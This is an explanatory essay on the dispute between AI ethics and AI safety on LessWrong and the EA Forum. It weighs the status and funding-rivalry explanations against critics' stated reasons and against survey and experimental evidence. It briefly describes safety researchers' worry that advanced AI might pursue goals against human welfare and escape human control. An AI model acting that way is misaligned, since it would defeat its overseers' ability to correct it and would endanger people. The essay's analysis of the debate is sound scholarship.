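# Status and funding rivalry as an explanation of the AI ethics–AI safety dispute on LessWrong and the EA Forum

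## The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety, and the forums that discussed it

AI ethics and AI safety are two communities of researchers and advocates who work on the harms of artificial intelligence and disagree, often bitterly, about which harms deserve attention. People in AI ethics concentrate on harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, while people in AI safety concentrate on catastrophes that more advanced systems might cause, up to human extinction. From about 2021 to 2024, some writers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), two online forums close to the safety community, argued that AI ethics researchers attacked AI safety because the two groups were competing for respect, attention, money and access to policymakers. The fullest version of this argument is a 2023 post by the AI safety researcher Steven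 Byrnes, who built on a 2021 post by the blogger Scott Alexander. The argument is a claim about the critics' motives, so it has to be compared with the reasons the critics themselves gave.

### The two communities

AI ethics grew out of work on algorithmic bias and fairness, critical theory, and the social study of science and technology, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas explain in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024). Researchers in this tradition tend to treat bias in a hiring or policing system as a social problem that the technology reproduces and amplifies, and they hold the system's developers responsible. Their main academic meeting is the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Their organisations include the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, which the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded, and the Distributed AI Research Institute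 (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google.

AI safety researchers study what happens once AI systems become capable enough to rival humans for control. They worry most that such a system might pursue goals that conflict with human welfare and that nobody could stop it. They use the term existential risk, or "x-risk", for the worst outcomes, in which everyone dies or humans permanently lose control of the future. Some of them work at nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. Others work inside the companies that build the most advanced systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a fact that AI ethics critics often bring up.

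AI safety has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. It also has close ties to the rationalists, a community that formed around LessWrong and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and tries to improve how people form beliefs and make decisions. Many people in both groups accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, largely because far more people may live in the future than live now. But a person can work on AI safety without being a longtermist, since someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years has ordinary reasons to worry about it. Brennan therefore argues in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that longtermists and their critics disagree more about facts than about philosophy.

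The quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson, who worked for a time on safety at OpenAI, said in a November 2022 talk that he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near-synonyms, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) quotes the remark in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and finds it exaggerated, though less than one would hope.

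Many people fit neither description, and a theory of rivalry between two camps leaves them out. Bristow and colleagues explicitly present the two camps as stereotypes, and find that members of both distrust technology companies' commitment to responsible AI and support many of the same policies. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, wrote as safety researchers and argued that present harms also need attention. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, jointly proposed American laws aimed at both current and future harms. There are also more than two parties. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) sorts the debate into three groups, one of them the accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. *AI Risks* (2023), published on Schneier on Security, includes people whose main interest is business revenue in its list of factions.

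### Events from 2020 to 2023

Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team and was already well known for research showing that facial recognition is less accurate on women and people of colour. In 2020 she wrote a paper with the linguist Emily M. Bender and others, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", about the risks of large language models, which now underlie chatbots. Google asked her to withdraw it, according to Kahn (2020) in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*. Hao (2020) reports in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* that Gebru announced on 2 December that the company had forced her out. NDTV reported that Google told its employees she had resigned. Within days, more than 1,400 Google staff had signed a letter of protest, according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

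That conflict was between an ethics researcher and a company. AI safety was not directly involved, but the conflict still influenced what came later. One grievance that Bristow and colleagues collect from the ethics side is that companies penalised people for raising present harms, while many of the same companies now spend money on the safety community's concerns, or at least profess to share them.

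In 2021 the philosopher Émile P. Torres published essays attacking longtermism, the best known of them in *Aeon*. Torres had belonged to the movement for about ten years and had worked on AI safety. Torres mainly argued that people who put enormous value on the distant future could come to justify neglecting or harming people alive today. In January 2022 Gebru quoted the *Aeon* essay in a Twitter thread criticising AI safety and longtermism, and EA Forum users debated how to answer her. That December, a month after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the effective altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried, she published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022). She wrote that effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda and feeding a race to build harmful systems. She also objected to the movement's money, which paid for institutes, think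 tanks and recruitment on university campuses.

The argument reached a wide public in 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. The letter combined the two sets of concerns, warning of propaganda and lost jobs as well as the loss of control of civilisation. Its first reference was the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

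Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes a reply in which the cited researchers agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* locates the harm in "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

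On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Unlike the pause letter, the statement did not mention present harms.

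### The distraction argument

Most of the complaints that the forum writers tried to explain date from the months after these two documents. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, said in June 2023 that people were using "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" to hijack attention from the problem regulators needed to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, said that the science-fiction story "distracts us from those tractable areas that we could start working on today". Buolamwini argued that October that when people rank hypothetical existential harms above existing ones, "it shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

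The argument starts with the harm AI already does to people, which researchers have documented and lawmakers could act on now. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by Alex Hanna of DAIR and Bender, lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. Legislators, journalists and funders have limited time and money, so if they spend it on extinction, the argument goes, they will spend less on these harms. In the magazine *Noema* in July 2023, Blake Richards and three other researchers added that public attention tends to concentrate on a single subject because people take cues from one another about what to attend to.

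Nearly everyone who makes this argument also thinks that extinction from AI is very unlikely or a fantasy. Hanna and Bender held that language models understand nothing and cannot reason, a judgement that later systems have made hard to defend. But if the danger is imaginary, the conclusion is reasonable, since diverting even a little effort towards it is a waste. Bristow and colleagues treat the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as one of the root differences between the camps. They trace many of the later disputes to it, including the one over whether one side can gain resources only if the other loses them. Whether talk of extinction has drawn attention away from present harms is a separate, empirical question.

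Häggström, who places himself mainly on the safety side, found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected each camp to accuse the other of stealing the limelight. The safety researchers he spoke to almost never objected to ethicists' work, but they did object to being told to stop talking. Hinton, for example, called extinction the more serious threat while saying that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently".

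A rivalry could produce this asymmetry, because the group that feels it is losing has more to complain about. Simple disagreement could also produce it. Safety researchers generally accept that algorithmic bias exists, but many of their critics do not accept that extinction risk does, and people seldom call a problem a distraction if they believe it is real.

### What the critics say drives AI safety

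Torres and Gebru have their own theory about their opponents, which centres on seven overlapping movements and beliefs that they group under the acronym TESCREAL. Transhumanism is the project of enhancing human beings through technology. Extropianism was its first organised movement, in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Singularitarians expect an abrupt break in history, perhaps when AI begins to improve itself, and cosmists look forward to posthuman minds spreading through space. The other three are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

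Torres defended treating the seven movements as one "bundle" in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig in June 2023. Torres argued that the same people shaped several of the movements, that each new one grew out of those before it, and that their memberships had always overlapped. On this account, the "doomers", who fear that AI will kill everyone, and the accelerationists, who want AI developed sooner, share one worldview. Both expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human or greater abilities, to determine whether humanity reaches a technological utopia.

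Torres and Gebru published the full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They ask why companies set out to build AGI and trace much of the motivation to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. According to the abstract on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. Torres and Gebru write that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while their builders use the language of "safety" to "evade accountability". They add that engineers cannot test AGI for safety as they would a product with a specific use, because AGI is too poorly defined.

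Brennan grants that the term picks out assumptions shared by people such as Yudkowsky and the accelerationist investor Marc Andreessen, but objects that Torres writes as though anyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. That seems right as a criticism of the label, but Torres and Gebru appear to believe what they say, which matters more for the question of motive. Someone who believes that AI safety carries eugenic ideas forward has a reason to oppose the field even if it never takes funding or press attention from anyone else.

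Other critics point to commercial interests. Hanna and Bender accuse corporate labs of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". *Nature*'s 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the image of an all-powerful AI encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the extinction statement shortly after suggesting that European rules, which dealt with present concerns such as privacy and policing, might drive the company out of Europe. Bristow and colleagues report a belief on the ethics side that the safety community has hijacked the conversation among regulators, academics and funders, and that it helps with recruitment at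 companies responsible for current harms.

Among the signatories, this theory is somewhat plausible for Altman, but much less so for Hinton, who had left Google that same month to speak about the dangers, or for academics who have no company to protect. Torres does not rely on it, and said in an interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), that profit is at most half of the explanation for the leading AI companies and ideology is the rest.

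Some critics did explicitly discuss money and authority. In the same conversation, Jacob Metcalf, of the research institute Data & Society, said that nonprofits tied to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how much "oxygen" that takes up. Amba Kak, a director of the AI Now Institute, told *Nature* that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". Metcalf and Kak presented competition as one of the things they objected to, and the forum writers added the claim that it lay behind the objections.

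### LessWrong and the EA Forum

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a site for essays on rationality, and AI has since become one of its main subjects. The EA Forum is the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. The two sites run on the same software, and many people write on both. Users can publish full posts or "quick takes", which are short notes that need less polish. They can also cross-post the same text to both sites, where each copy has its own comments and votes.

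Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. Users with more karma cast heavier votes, and anyone can cast a "strong" vote worth several ordinary ones. *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), which shared the pause letter on the EA Forum, reached a score of 220. Because votes are weighted, this does not mean that 220 people approved of the post. Nor does it show that voters agreed with the letter, since people upvote posts for being useful, well argued or timely. On comments, both sites now let readers record agreement separately from karma. A high score on a post about AI ethics therefore shows that the people who voted liked it on balance, but it is weak evidence of how many forum users share its view.

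Forum writers often treated two explanations as one. According to the status explanation, the distraction argument expresses a contest over which group gets respect and authority. According to the funding-rivalry explanation, critics attack AI safety because they compete with it for grants, jobs, attention or policy access. Either motive can exist without the other. For example, a researcher with secure grants can still resent losing authority to newcomers.

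## The argument that "distraction" complaints are about group status

The status explanation grew out of a puzzle about how people argue. In July 2021 Scott Alexander criticised the economist Daron Acemoglu for dismissing long-term fears about AI. Some of Alexander's readers defended Acemoglu with the distraction argument. They said that public interest in AI is limited, so someone who thinks near-term risks such as unemployment or autonomous weapons are bigger can fairly ask for more of that interest to go to them.

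### Alexander on worries that compete

Alexander replied the next day in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* He granted that the argument might make sense, but asked why nobody reasons this way about anything else. He had never heard anyone say that people should worry about the police faking evidence instead of police brutality. Those two complaints help each other, since either one persuades the public that the police abuse their power. Nor do people say that the public should worry about new COVID variants instead of Republican obstruction in Congress. Those subjects are too far apart to compete, even though every newspaper column about one could have been about the other.

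If attention to one problem helps related problems and hardly affects unrelated ones, few pairs could compete for attention. Alexander looked for such a pair among cases that resemble AI, where one danger is large and speculative and the other is smaller and obvious. He tried nuclear war against the civil war then going on in Ethiopia, and pandemic preparedness against everyday deaths from pneumonia. In both cases, telling people to drop the first for the second still sounded wrong to him.

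He then borrowed the distinction between complements and substitutes from economics. Two goods are complements if having more of one makes people want more of the other, and substitutes if it makes them want less. Concern about police brutality and concern about fabricated evidence are probably complements. Many other pairs are neither. Vineyards and space programmes, for example, both use land and labour but don't meaningfully compete. Calling extinction risk a distraction from present AI harms treats the two as substitutes, and Alexander remarked sarcastically that they would then be the only two substitutes in the "entire intellectual universe". The nearest political parallel he could find was the taunt that abortion opponents who really cared about fetuses would work on neonatal health, which he considered bad faith. His evidence was his own sense of what people do and don't say, and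 he admitted that it is hard to tell whether any two topics are complements or substitutes.

Competition for money seemed more plausible to Alexander than competition for attention. He remembered an article arguing that funders should pay for social support for disabled people instead of research into cures. That made sense to him, because a charity or agency with a disability budget has to divide it somehow. But AI had no common budget. The money for work on long-term AI risk came from donors such as Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-making fund run by effective altruists. If they gave up on AI, Alexander argued, the fund would probably turn to nuclear war or pandemics, and Musk to another project of his own. Neither would pay for work on algorithmic bias. Acemoglu would have better luck with donors who already funded efforts to fight unemployment.

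Alexander guessed that the complaint kept coming back because a truce between causes had broken down. Advocates normally promote their own cause and let funders choose, but the truce fails when people regard another cause as worthless. In his account, opinion writers see long-term AI risk as "silly and costless to defund", so they think funders could easily put the money to better use, and they are surprised and angry when donors who take the risk seriously refuse to move it. His remedy was to make the funding better known.

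In this account, Alexander's critics sincerely think the risk is silly and are mistaken about who pays for work on it, and neither jealousy nor status plays a part. His funding argument applies only to private donors who have already made up their minds, not to a legislature deciding what to put in a bill. By 2023, critics such as Buolamwini feared losing legislative attention, among other things.

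### Byrnes's status explanation

Byrnes thought Alexander had been "insufficiently cynical". Byrnes's 2023 post begins with the same puzzle and argues that the distraction argument, read literally, implies things that almost nobody believes. If attention is finite and every cause therefore takes from every other, then talk of police incompetence distracts from police corruption, and talk of health care reform distracts from climate change. But stories about incompetent police may well lead to more stories about corrupt police, and fewer about real estate or the drug Ozempic.

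Byrnes expected something similar with AI, because some remedies would address both current harms and extinction risk. Large models are very hard to inspect, which makes both today's social media algorithms and more dangerous future systems harder to deal with. International tracking of large training runs might help against disinformation, copyright infringement and AI-assisted phishing as well as extinction.

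Byrnes allowed one exception for effective altruists, who do say that one good cause takes from another. They do so as part of "cause prioritisation", which means comparing problems by how much good a person's money or working life could do on each. Doing this properly requires estimating when dangerous AI might arrive, how many suffering chickens are as bad as one suffering human, and how better government in Spain compares with preventing malaria deaths. Byrnes wrote that he would be "shocked" if anyone had reached the distraction argument through an honest attempt at this. He added that people who do attempt it tend to put extinction from AI at or near the top.

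Byrnes is probably right that few critics have made such a comparison. But as he says, hardly anyone makes one about any cause, so we can't infer much from its absence about why a person holds a view. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at practically zero can dismiss the risk without comparing it to causes such as chicken welfare.

Byrnes instead explained the complaints as a contest over status. In his account, endorsing work on extinction risk implies that its leading advocates, such as Yudkowsky, were right and that prominent opponents, such as Gebru, were wrong. The advocates gain respect and the opponents lose it. People then give more weight to the advocates' other views, especially on AI, and less to the opponents'. If the advocates care less about present harms than the opponents do, each success for extinction risk sets back work on present harms, even if it diverts no funding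 or press coverage. Byrnes thought this picture of the two groups was too simple, but his explanation requires only that some people hold it, and he believed that some did.

The same idea explains why the complaint sounds absurd when applied to the police. The people who complain most about police incompetence are generally also the people who complain most about corruption, so putting them on the evening news helps both causes. Byrnes contrasted this with an imagined left-wing American who says that endless wars against drug cartels distract from methadone clinics and poverty reduction. That complaint sounds natural, and he thought this was because Americans who want to send troops against the cartels and those who want to reduce poverty oppose each other on almost everything.

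The drug example cannot show whether political hostility or disagreement about what works makes the "distraction" complaint sound natural, because the two occur together here. A person who favours methadone clinics very likely also thinks that fighting cartels fails and does damage of its own, and could call it a distraction while having nothing against the people who support it.

Byrnes did not think anyone was "explicitly thinking" this way, and he asked readers only to consider that something like it was "lurking below the surface". He had been blunter in an earlier comment on LessWrong. At a public debate in June 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Mitchell said that even talking about the possibility was a dangerous distraction from problems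 such as misinformation and bias. Byrnes objected in his post *Munk AI debate* that by this logic "everything distracts from everything". A reader replied that the public does need sane priorities, because bad actors use unimportant controversies to keep people from noticing how they are being exploited.

Byrnes first defended his objection, then added that after thinking about it overnight he found it "kinda political". He wrote that advocating for a cause raises the status of the people associated with it, and that status is zero-sum, so one group can gain only what another loses. He thought people usually covered this up with rationalisations. He was looking for a motive to explain an argument that made no sense to him, and did not base his explanation on anything a particular critic had said or done.

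He ended the post by advising his fellow safety advocates to press for work on extinction risk without apology, but never to ask for it instead of work on present harms, a framing he called misleading and self-destructive. If someone raises a present harm during a conversation about extinction, he said, advocates can return to extinction afterwards but should not say that the present harm matters less. He also wanted people to know that opinion on extinction risk does not follow political lines. Tristan Harris worries about current technology and believes in extinction risk, while Gebru worries about current technology and does not. In one American survey, the answers of Democrats, Republicans and independents about extinction risk differed by no more than six percentage points. His advice is sound even if the status explanation is wrong, since someone who just doubts the risk will also resent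 hearing that their own problem matters less.

### Replies from readers

A commenter on the EA Forum offered the most damaging comparison. In it, a police reformer suddenly finds article after article warning that demons have possessed the police. Byrnes sees extinction and bias as two real problems, like police incompetence and police corruption, but to a sceptic about extinction risk, extinction is more like demonic possession. If an interviewer asked the reformer about demons, the reformer would naturally call them a distraction from corruption, and the commenter thought this defensible.

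Byrnes replied that the reformer's tone would depend on whose side the believers in demons seemed to be on. He described a climate scientist, Alice, who has to respond to environmentalists with mystical ideas about the Earth. She finds many of their beliefs nuts but regards them as allies, so she praises their views on deforestation and moves on. A friendly reformer could likewise say that people talk about demons because they can tell something is wrong with the police, and that they have every right to be angry. AI critics could have welcomed the new suspicion of technology companies and directed it towards copyright. Many instead attacked the people worried about extinction, which Byrnes took as a sign that they saw those people as opponents.

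The commenter liked the imagined speech and agreed that some critics do dislike the safety community, but argued that treating the dispute as a team sport made the critics seem more irrational than they were. Sceptics have good reason to keep their distance, because if the predictions fail, anyone who went along with them may look foolish. Gebru also thinks that safety advocates do more harm than good, for example by helping to start OpenAI. The commenter added that if Alice's mystics were blocking renewable energy to protect the Earth's chakras, and promising that a spirit would appear within five years, she would stop being polite and start debunking them.

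Disbelief in extinction risk is therefore enough to explain why someone would call it a distraction. It does not fully explain the hostility, and Byrnes has a point there. But critics who think the safety community does harm also have a reason to be hostile, and Torres and Gebru set out that belief at length. Telling the two explanations apart would require evidence of whether critics disliked the group before they dismissed the risk or only afterwards, and neither Byrnes nor the commenter had any.

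A reader of the LessWrong copy questioned the police example. This reader does not follow the subject closely and has something like a single needle for concerns about the police, which each new complaint moves towards "valid" or "overblown". An exaggerated complaint about incompetence therefore makes the reader less likely to take misconduct seriously. If many people form opinions this way, and if fears of extinction are exaggerated, those fears could do real damage to the case against present harms. The damage would come from lost credibility, so it could happen without a fixed number of headlines or two rival groups. As the reader said, this argument depends on the critic being right about which concerns are exaggerated.

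Someone else was about 75 percent confident that Byrnes had misunderstood how newspapers work, because many reporters have an assigned subject, so an article about extinction will partly replace other technology articles. Byrnes answered that this might be true in the very short term, but that far more reporters probably covered Ukraine after Russia invaded in February 2022 than before. Editors can evidently assign more reporters to a big enough story.

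A politician's time is harder to expand. *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, a LessWrong post, defends the literal reading partly for this reason, and adds that lawyers drafting a bill to prevent extinction may leave out current harms. LessWrong users voted the post down heavily. One compared it to a bad college essay, and another asked whether it was satire. Those complaints are about the writing, not about whether lawmakers neglect one problem when they take up the other.

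Another EA Forum commenter had mostly seen people use "distraction" to ask others to stay on topic, as when a group's discussion of AI ethics gets nowhere because somebody keeps bringing up AI safety. The commenter compared this to a man raising a related subject before a group of women have finished discussing their experiences as women. Byrnes similarly tells safety advocates that caring about a bigger problem does not entitle them to change the subject. This meaning of "distraction" fits an online discussion or an interview well, but it hardly fits a newspaper article about what governments should do.

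"Distraction" can also mean a deliberate diversion. According to another commenter, journalists usually mean that extinction happens to draw people's attention, while many people in AI ethics mean that technology companies invented the story to hide their misconduct. Byrnes had therefore answered the journalists' version and missed the one that many ethicists hold.

People in AI safety have answered this version elsewhere. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the story of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false". He said the concerns go back decades and are older than OpenAI or Anthropic, though he allowed that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. Forum users have added that Meta, which is not known for its integrity, hardly ever mentions extinction, and that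 a company has little to gain from convincing governments that its industry might kill everyone.

These are good arguments against the idea that companies invented the fear, but a company can still benefit from an old fear. Critics who suspect a diversion also want to hold companies to account, and that motive does not depend on how much respect Yudkowsky or Gebru receives.

### Sincere disbelief and the size of the risk

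Byrnes reached the status explanation by elimination, because the literal reading of the argument made no sense to him. That reasoning works only if it rules out the other explanations, and an obvious one was sincere disbelief, which Alexander had already used. Sincere disbelief also fits Mitchell, whose remarks prompted the LessWrong comment. By Byrnes's own account, she rejected any existential risk in the foreseeable future. *Munk Debate on AI*, another post about the event, says her central view was that superhuman AI is too far off to take seriously now. Progress since then has made that view much harder to hold, but it is enough to explain her complaint. Byrnes himself assumed that all four debaters mostly believed what they were saying.

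Some people who make the "distraction" argument have no obvious stake in the status of AI ethics researchers. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the EA Forum, argued that long-range forecasts deserve little confidence, so extinction risk distracts from harms people can already observe. Alexander collected similar doubts from his readers in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. One of them, Deiseach, promised to worry about fifty-foot dogs "after you get this normal dog's teeth out of my backside".

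Alexander and his readers also debated whether it was too early to work on AI risk, and their arguments did not require a theory about anyone's motives. One reader, Dionysus, argued that an engineer in Constantinople in 1400 might have foreseen that explosives would one day destroy whole cities, but a committee to prevent this could have done nothing useful about nuclear weapons. A person can therefore accept that AI may become dangerous and still think it is too early to work on the problem. Alexander answered that such comparisons can support either side, since a citizen of Constantinople had no reason to worry about nuclear weapons but good reason to worry about Ottoman cannons. He told another reader, who preferred to work on today's problems, that early work can help, because programmers in 1970 could have avoided the Y2K bug by storing years with four digits.

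Still, respect matters in the dispute. Bristow and colleagues report that AI ethics researchers feel the safety community dismisses their expertise, and that many of them struggled for years to attract attention and funding. They list the dismissal of ethicists' concerns as "merely arguments about status" among the slights, so the status explanation has itself become a source of resentment. A critic can both disbelieve in the risk and resent the people who gain respect by warning about it.

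To support the status explanation, Byrnes would need cases in which critics judged the same claim differently depending on who made it. The pause letter comes close to a test. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors criticised it even though its first citation was to their paper. If they had mainly wanted recognition, they might have welcomed it more warmly. But the letter may also have raised the standing of the longtermists behind it, so the criticism does not rule out a rivalry between groups.

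Evidence of a motive would not settle how large the risk is. On Byrnes's account, safety advocates gain respect if people accept the risk, just as their critics gain respect if people reject it. If a stake in the outcome discredited Gebru's opinion, it would discredit Yudkowsky's too. Byrnes treated the probability as the important question. He wrote after the debate that if AI has more than a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction within 50 years, as he believes, it deserves attention even if it distracts from other serious problems, but that if the chance is "1-in-a-gazillion", there is no reason to think about it. In an earlier reply to Blake Richards, he imagined Richards answering that the probability was that small, and called this "the crux of our disagreement".

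## Evidence on whether the two causes compete for attention, money and policy

Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI in one year, 60 about present harms and 10 about extinction. The next year AI is bigger news, and the paper publishes 400, including 160 about present harms and 120 about extinction. Articles about present harms have fallen from 60 percent of the total to 40 percent, but there are 100 more of them.

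Both sides could use these figures. People who make the distraction argument are usually talking about shares, because a front page or a politician's week has a fixed size, while those who reject it usually point to totals, which have gone up. Neither figure shows whether extinction drew attention away from present harms. That depends on how many articles about present harms the paper would have published if nobody had mentioned extinction, which could be 200 or 100.

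### Grunewald's 2023 study

Late in 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, complained on the EA Forum that people kept asserting or denying the distraction argument without looking at any evidence. He looked at what had happened since that spring, when the pause letter and the extinction statement put extinction risk in the news. He used five kinds of evidence (policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and a comparison with environmentalism) and considered each weak on its own.

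The main new policy was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, among other things, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Grunewald found that some people who work on present harms criticized the order, but they complained that it would be hard to enforce or paid too little attention to how companies develop AI, not that it neglected present harms. Members of Congress had also introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference.

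The British government's AI Safety Summit that November suggests instead that the two causes do compete. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out, but gave it less weight than the executive order because international meetings suit risks that cross borders, a reason the organisers had also given. That reason is sensible, but the number of roundtables was fixed, so one subject could gain a roundtable only if another lost one. However, the government might not have called a summit if it had worried only about bias.

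Google searches gave Grunewald something to measure. He assumed that general interest in AI drives searches about extinction risk and also searches about, say, algorithmic bias. He then estimated whether, at a given level of interest in AI, more searches about extinction went with more or fewer searches about bias. The result is the effect of extinction talk only if nothing else moves both kinds of search. A Senate hearing that covered both subjects would break that assumption, and Grunewald conceded that his model was not accurate. These are some of his estimates, in standard deviations:

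| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in extinction risk | 95% interval | Change in searches after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily M. Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| "AI ethics" | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

An effect of 0.3 is fairly small, about enough to move a topic from the middle of its usual range to the 62nd percentile. Grunewald tested 14 topics, people and organisations. The interval included zero for ten of them, and of the other four, two were gains and two were losses. He named copyright as the only possible exception to his finding that extinction talk had not reduced interest in present harms, but the interval for "AI ethics" also lies entirely below zero. Searches for both rose a good deal, and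 the model implies that they would have risen slightly more without the talk of extinction. None of these figures is strong evidence, though. The model also attributes a bigger boost from extinction talk to Bender than to Yudkowsky (0.1), relative to how much searches for each of them normally vary.

On Twitter, well-known ethicists gained followers at least as fast during and after the coverage of extinction risk as before it. Whittaker, Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan all saw sudden jumps around that time. Some of the new followers may have come to watch the argument, but they were still paying attention to the ethicists.

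Foundations that already funded AI ethics continued to do so. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three. Its grants to DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. The MacArthur Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $500,000 in 2023, though possibly before that spring. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not say over how many years. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so Grunewald concluded only that the worst and most immediate losses had not happened.

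Grunewald found the least evidence in environmentalism. Defenders of AI safety sometimes remark that nobody accuses people who worry about climate tipping points of distracting from overfishing or the decline of birds, which is close to Alexander's argument about the police. Grunewald doubted this, because he thought that few environmentalists care only about present damage and that those few do complain about climate change getting all the attention. They may have a case, since air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Over the past decade, exposure to dirty outdoor air has fallen in richer countries and stayed very high in poorer ones, but neither trend shows what would have happened if people had worried less about the climate. If Grunewald is right about the complaints, climate change and present environmental damage are a pair of causes of the kind Alexander was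 looking for and overlooked.

Grunewald concluded that the question did not matter much. Like Byrnes, he thought the real dispute was about the size of the risks, and that agreement on this would end the argument about distraction. One commenter thought this overlooked left-wing ideology, which they saw as the main motive of some prominent critics.

His evidence ends about eight months after the pause letter, too early to show slow effects on careers or budgets. But it is very hard to reconcile with a sudden collapse of interest in present harms.

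### What people think after reading about extinction

Someone taking a course on AI safety independently reached the same conclusion with a survey of 82 people, posted on the EA Forum shortly afterwards. People who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about AI bias (a correlation of 0.28). The survey asked some people about safety first and others about bias first. Those asked about safety first did not rate bias as less significant or give less support to policy and research on it. If anything, they supported policy against bias slightly more. However, a survey this small could easily have missed a moderate effect.

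The post also argued that the two causes help each other in lawmaking. Some members of the European Parliament had written their own version of the pause letter, in which they doubted its warnings about extinction, and this may have sped up the EU's AI Act. A commenter found the argument "a little too self-serving", objecting that many analysts of extinction risk have wanted only a few companies to build advanced AI, so that there would be less of a race, and that concentrating power this way makes present harms worse. The commenter also objected that a government that took extinction seriously would sacrifice civil liberties it would otherwise protect. The survey's author replied that other laws could limit the power of large companies, and that the two sides disagree about facts but share moral principles.

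The commenter was right that some policies conflict, and more attention for both causes would not change that. For example, a law restricting who may train large models could pass even in a year when present harms get record coverage.

In April 2025, Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reported a much larger test, made up of three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect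 the answers. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

On a five-point scale, the catastrophic headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Belief that AI could cause immediate harm also rose rather than fell, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 increase was no longer significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they tested. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

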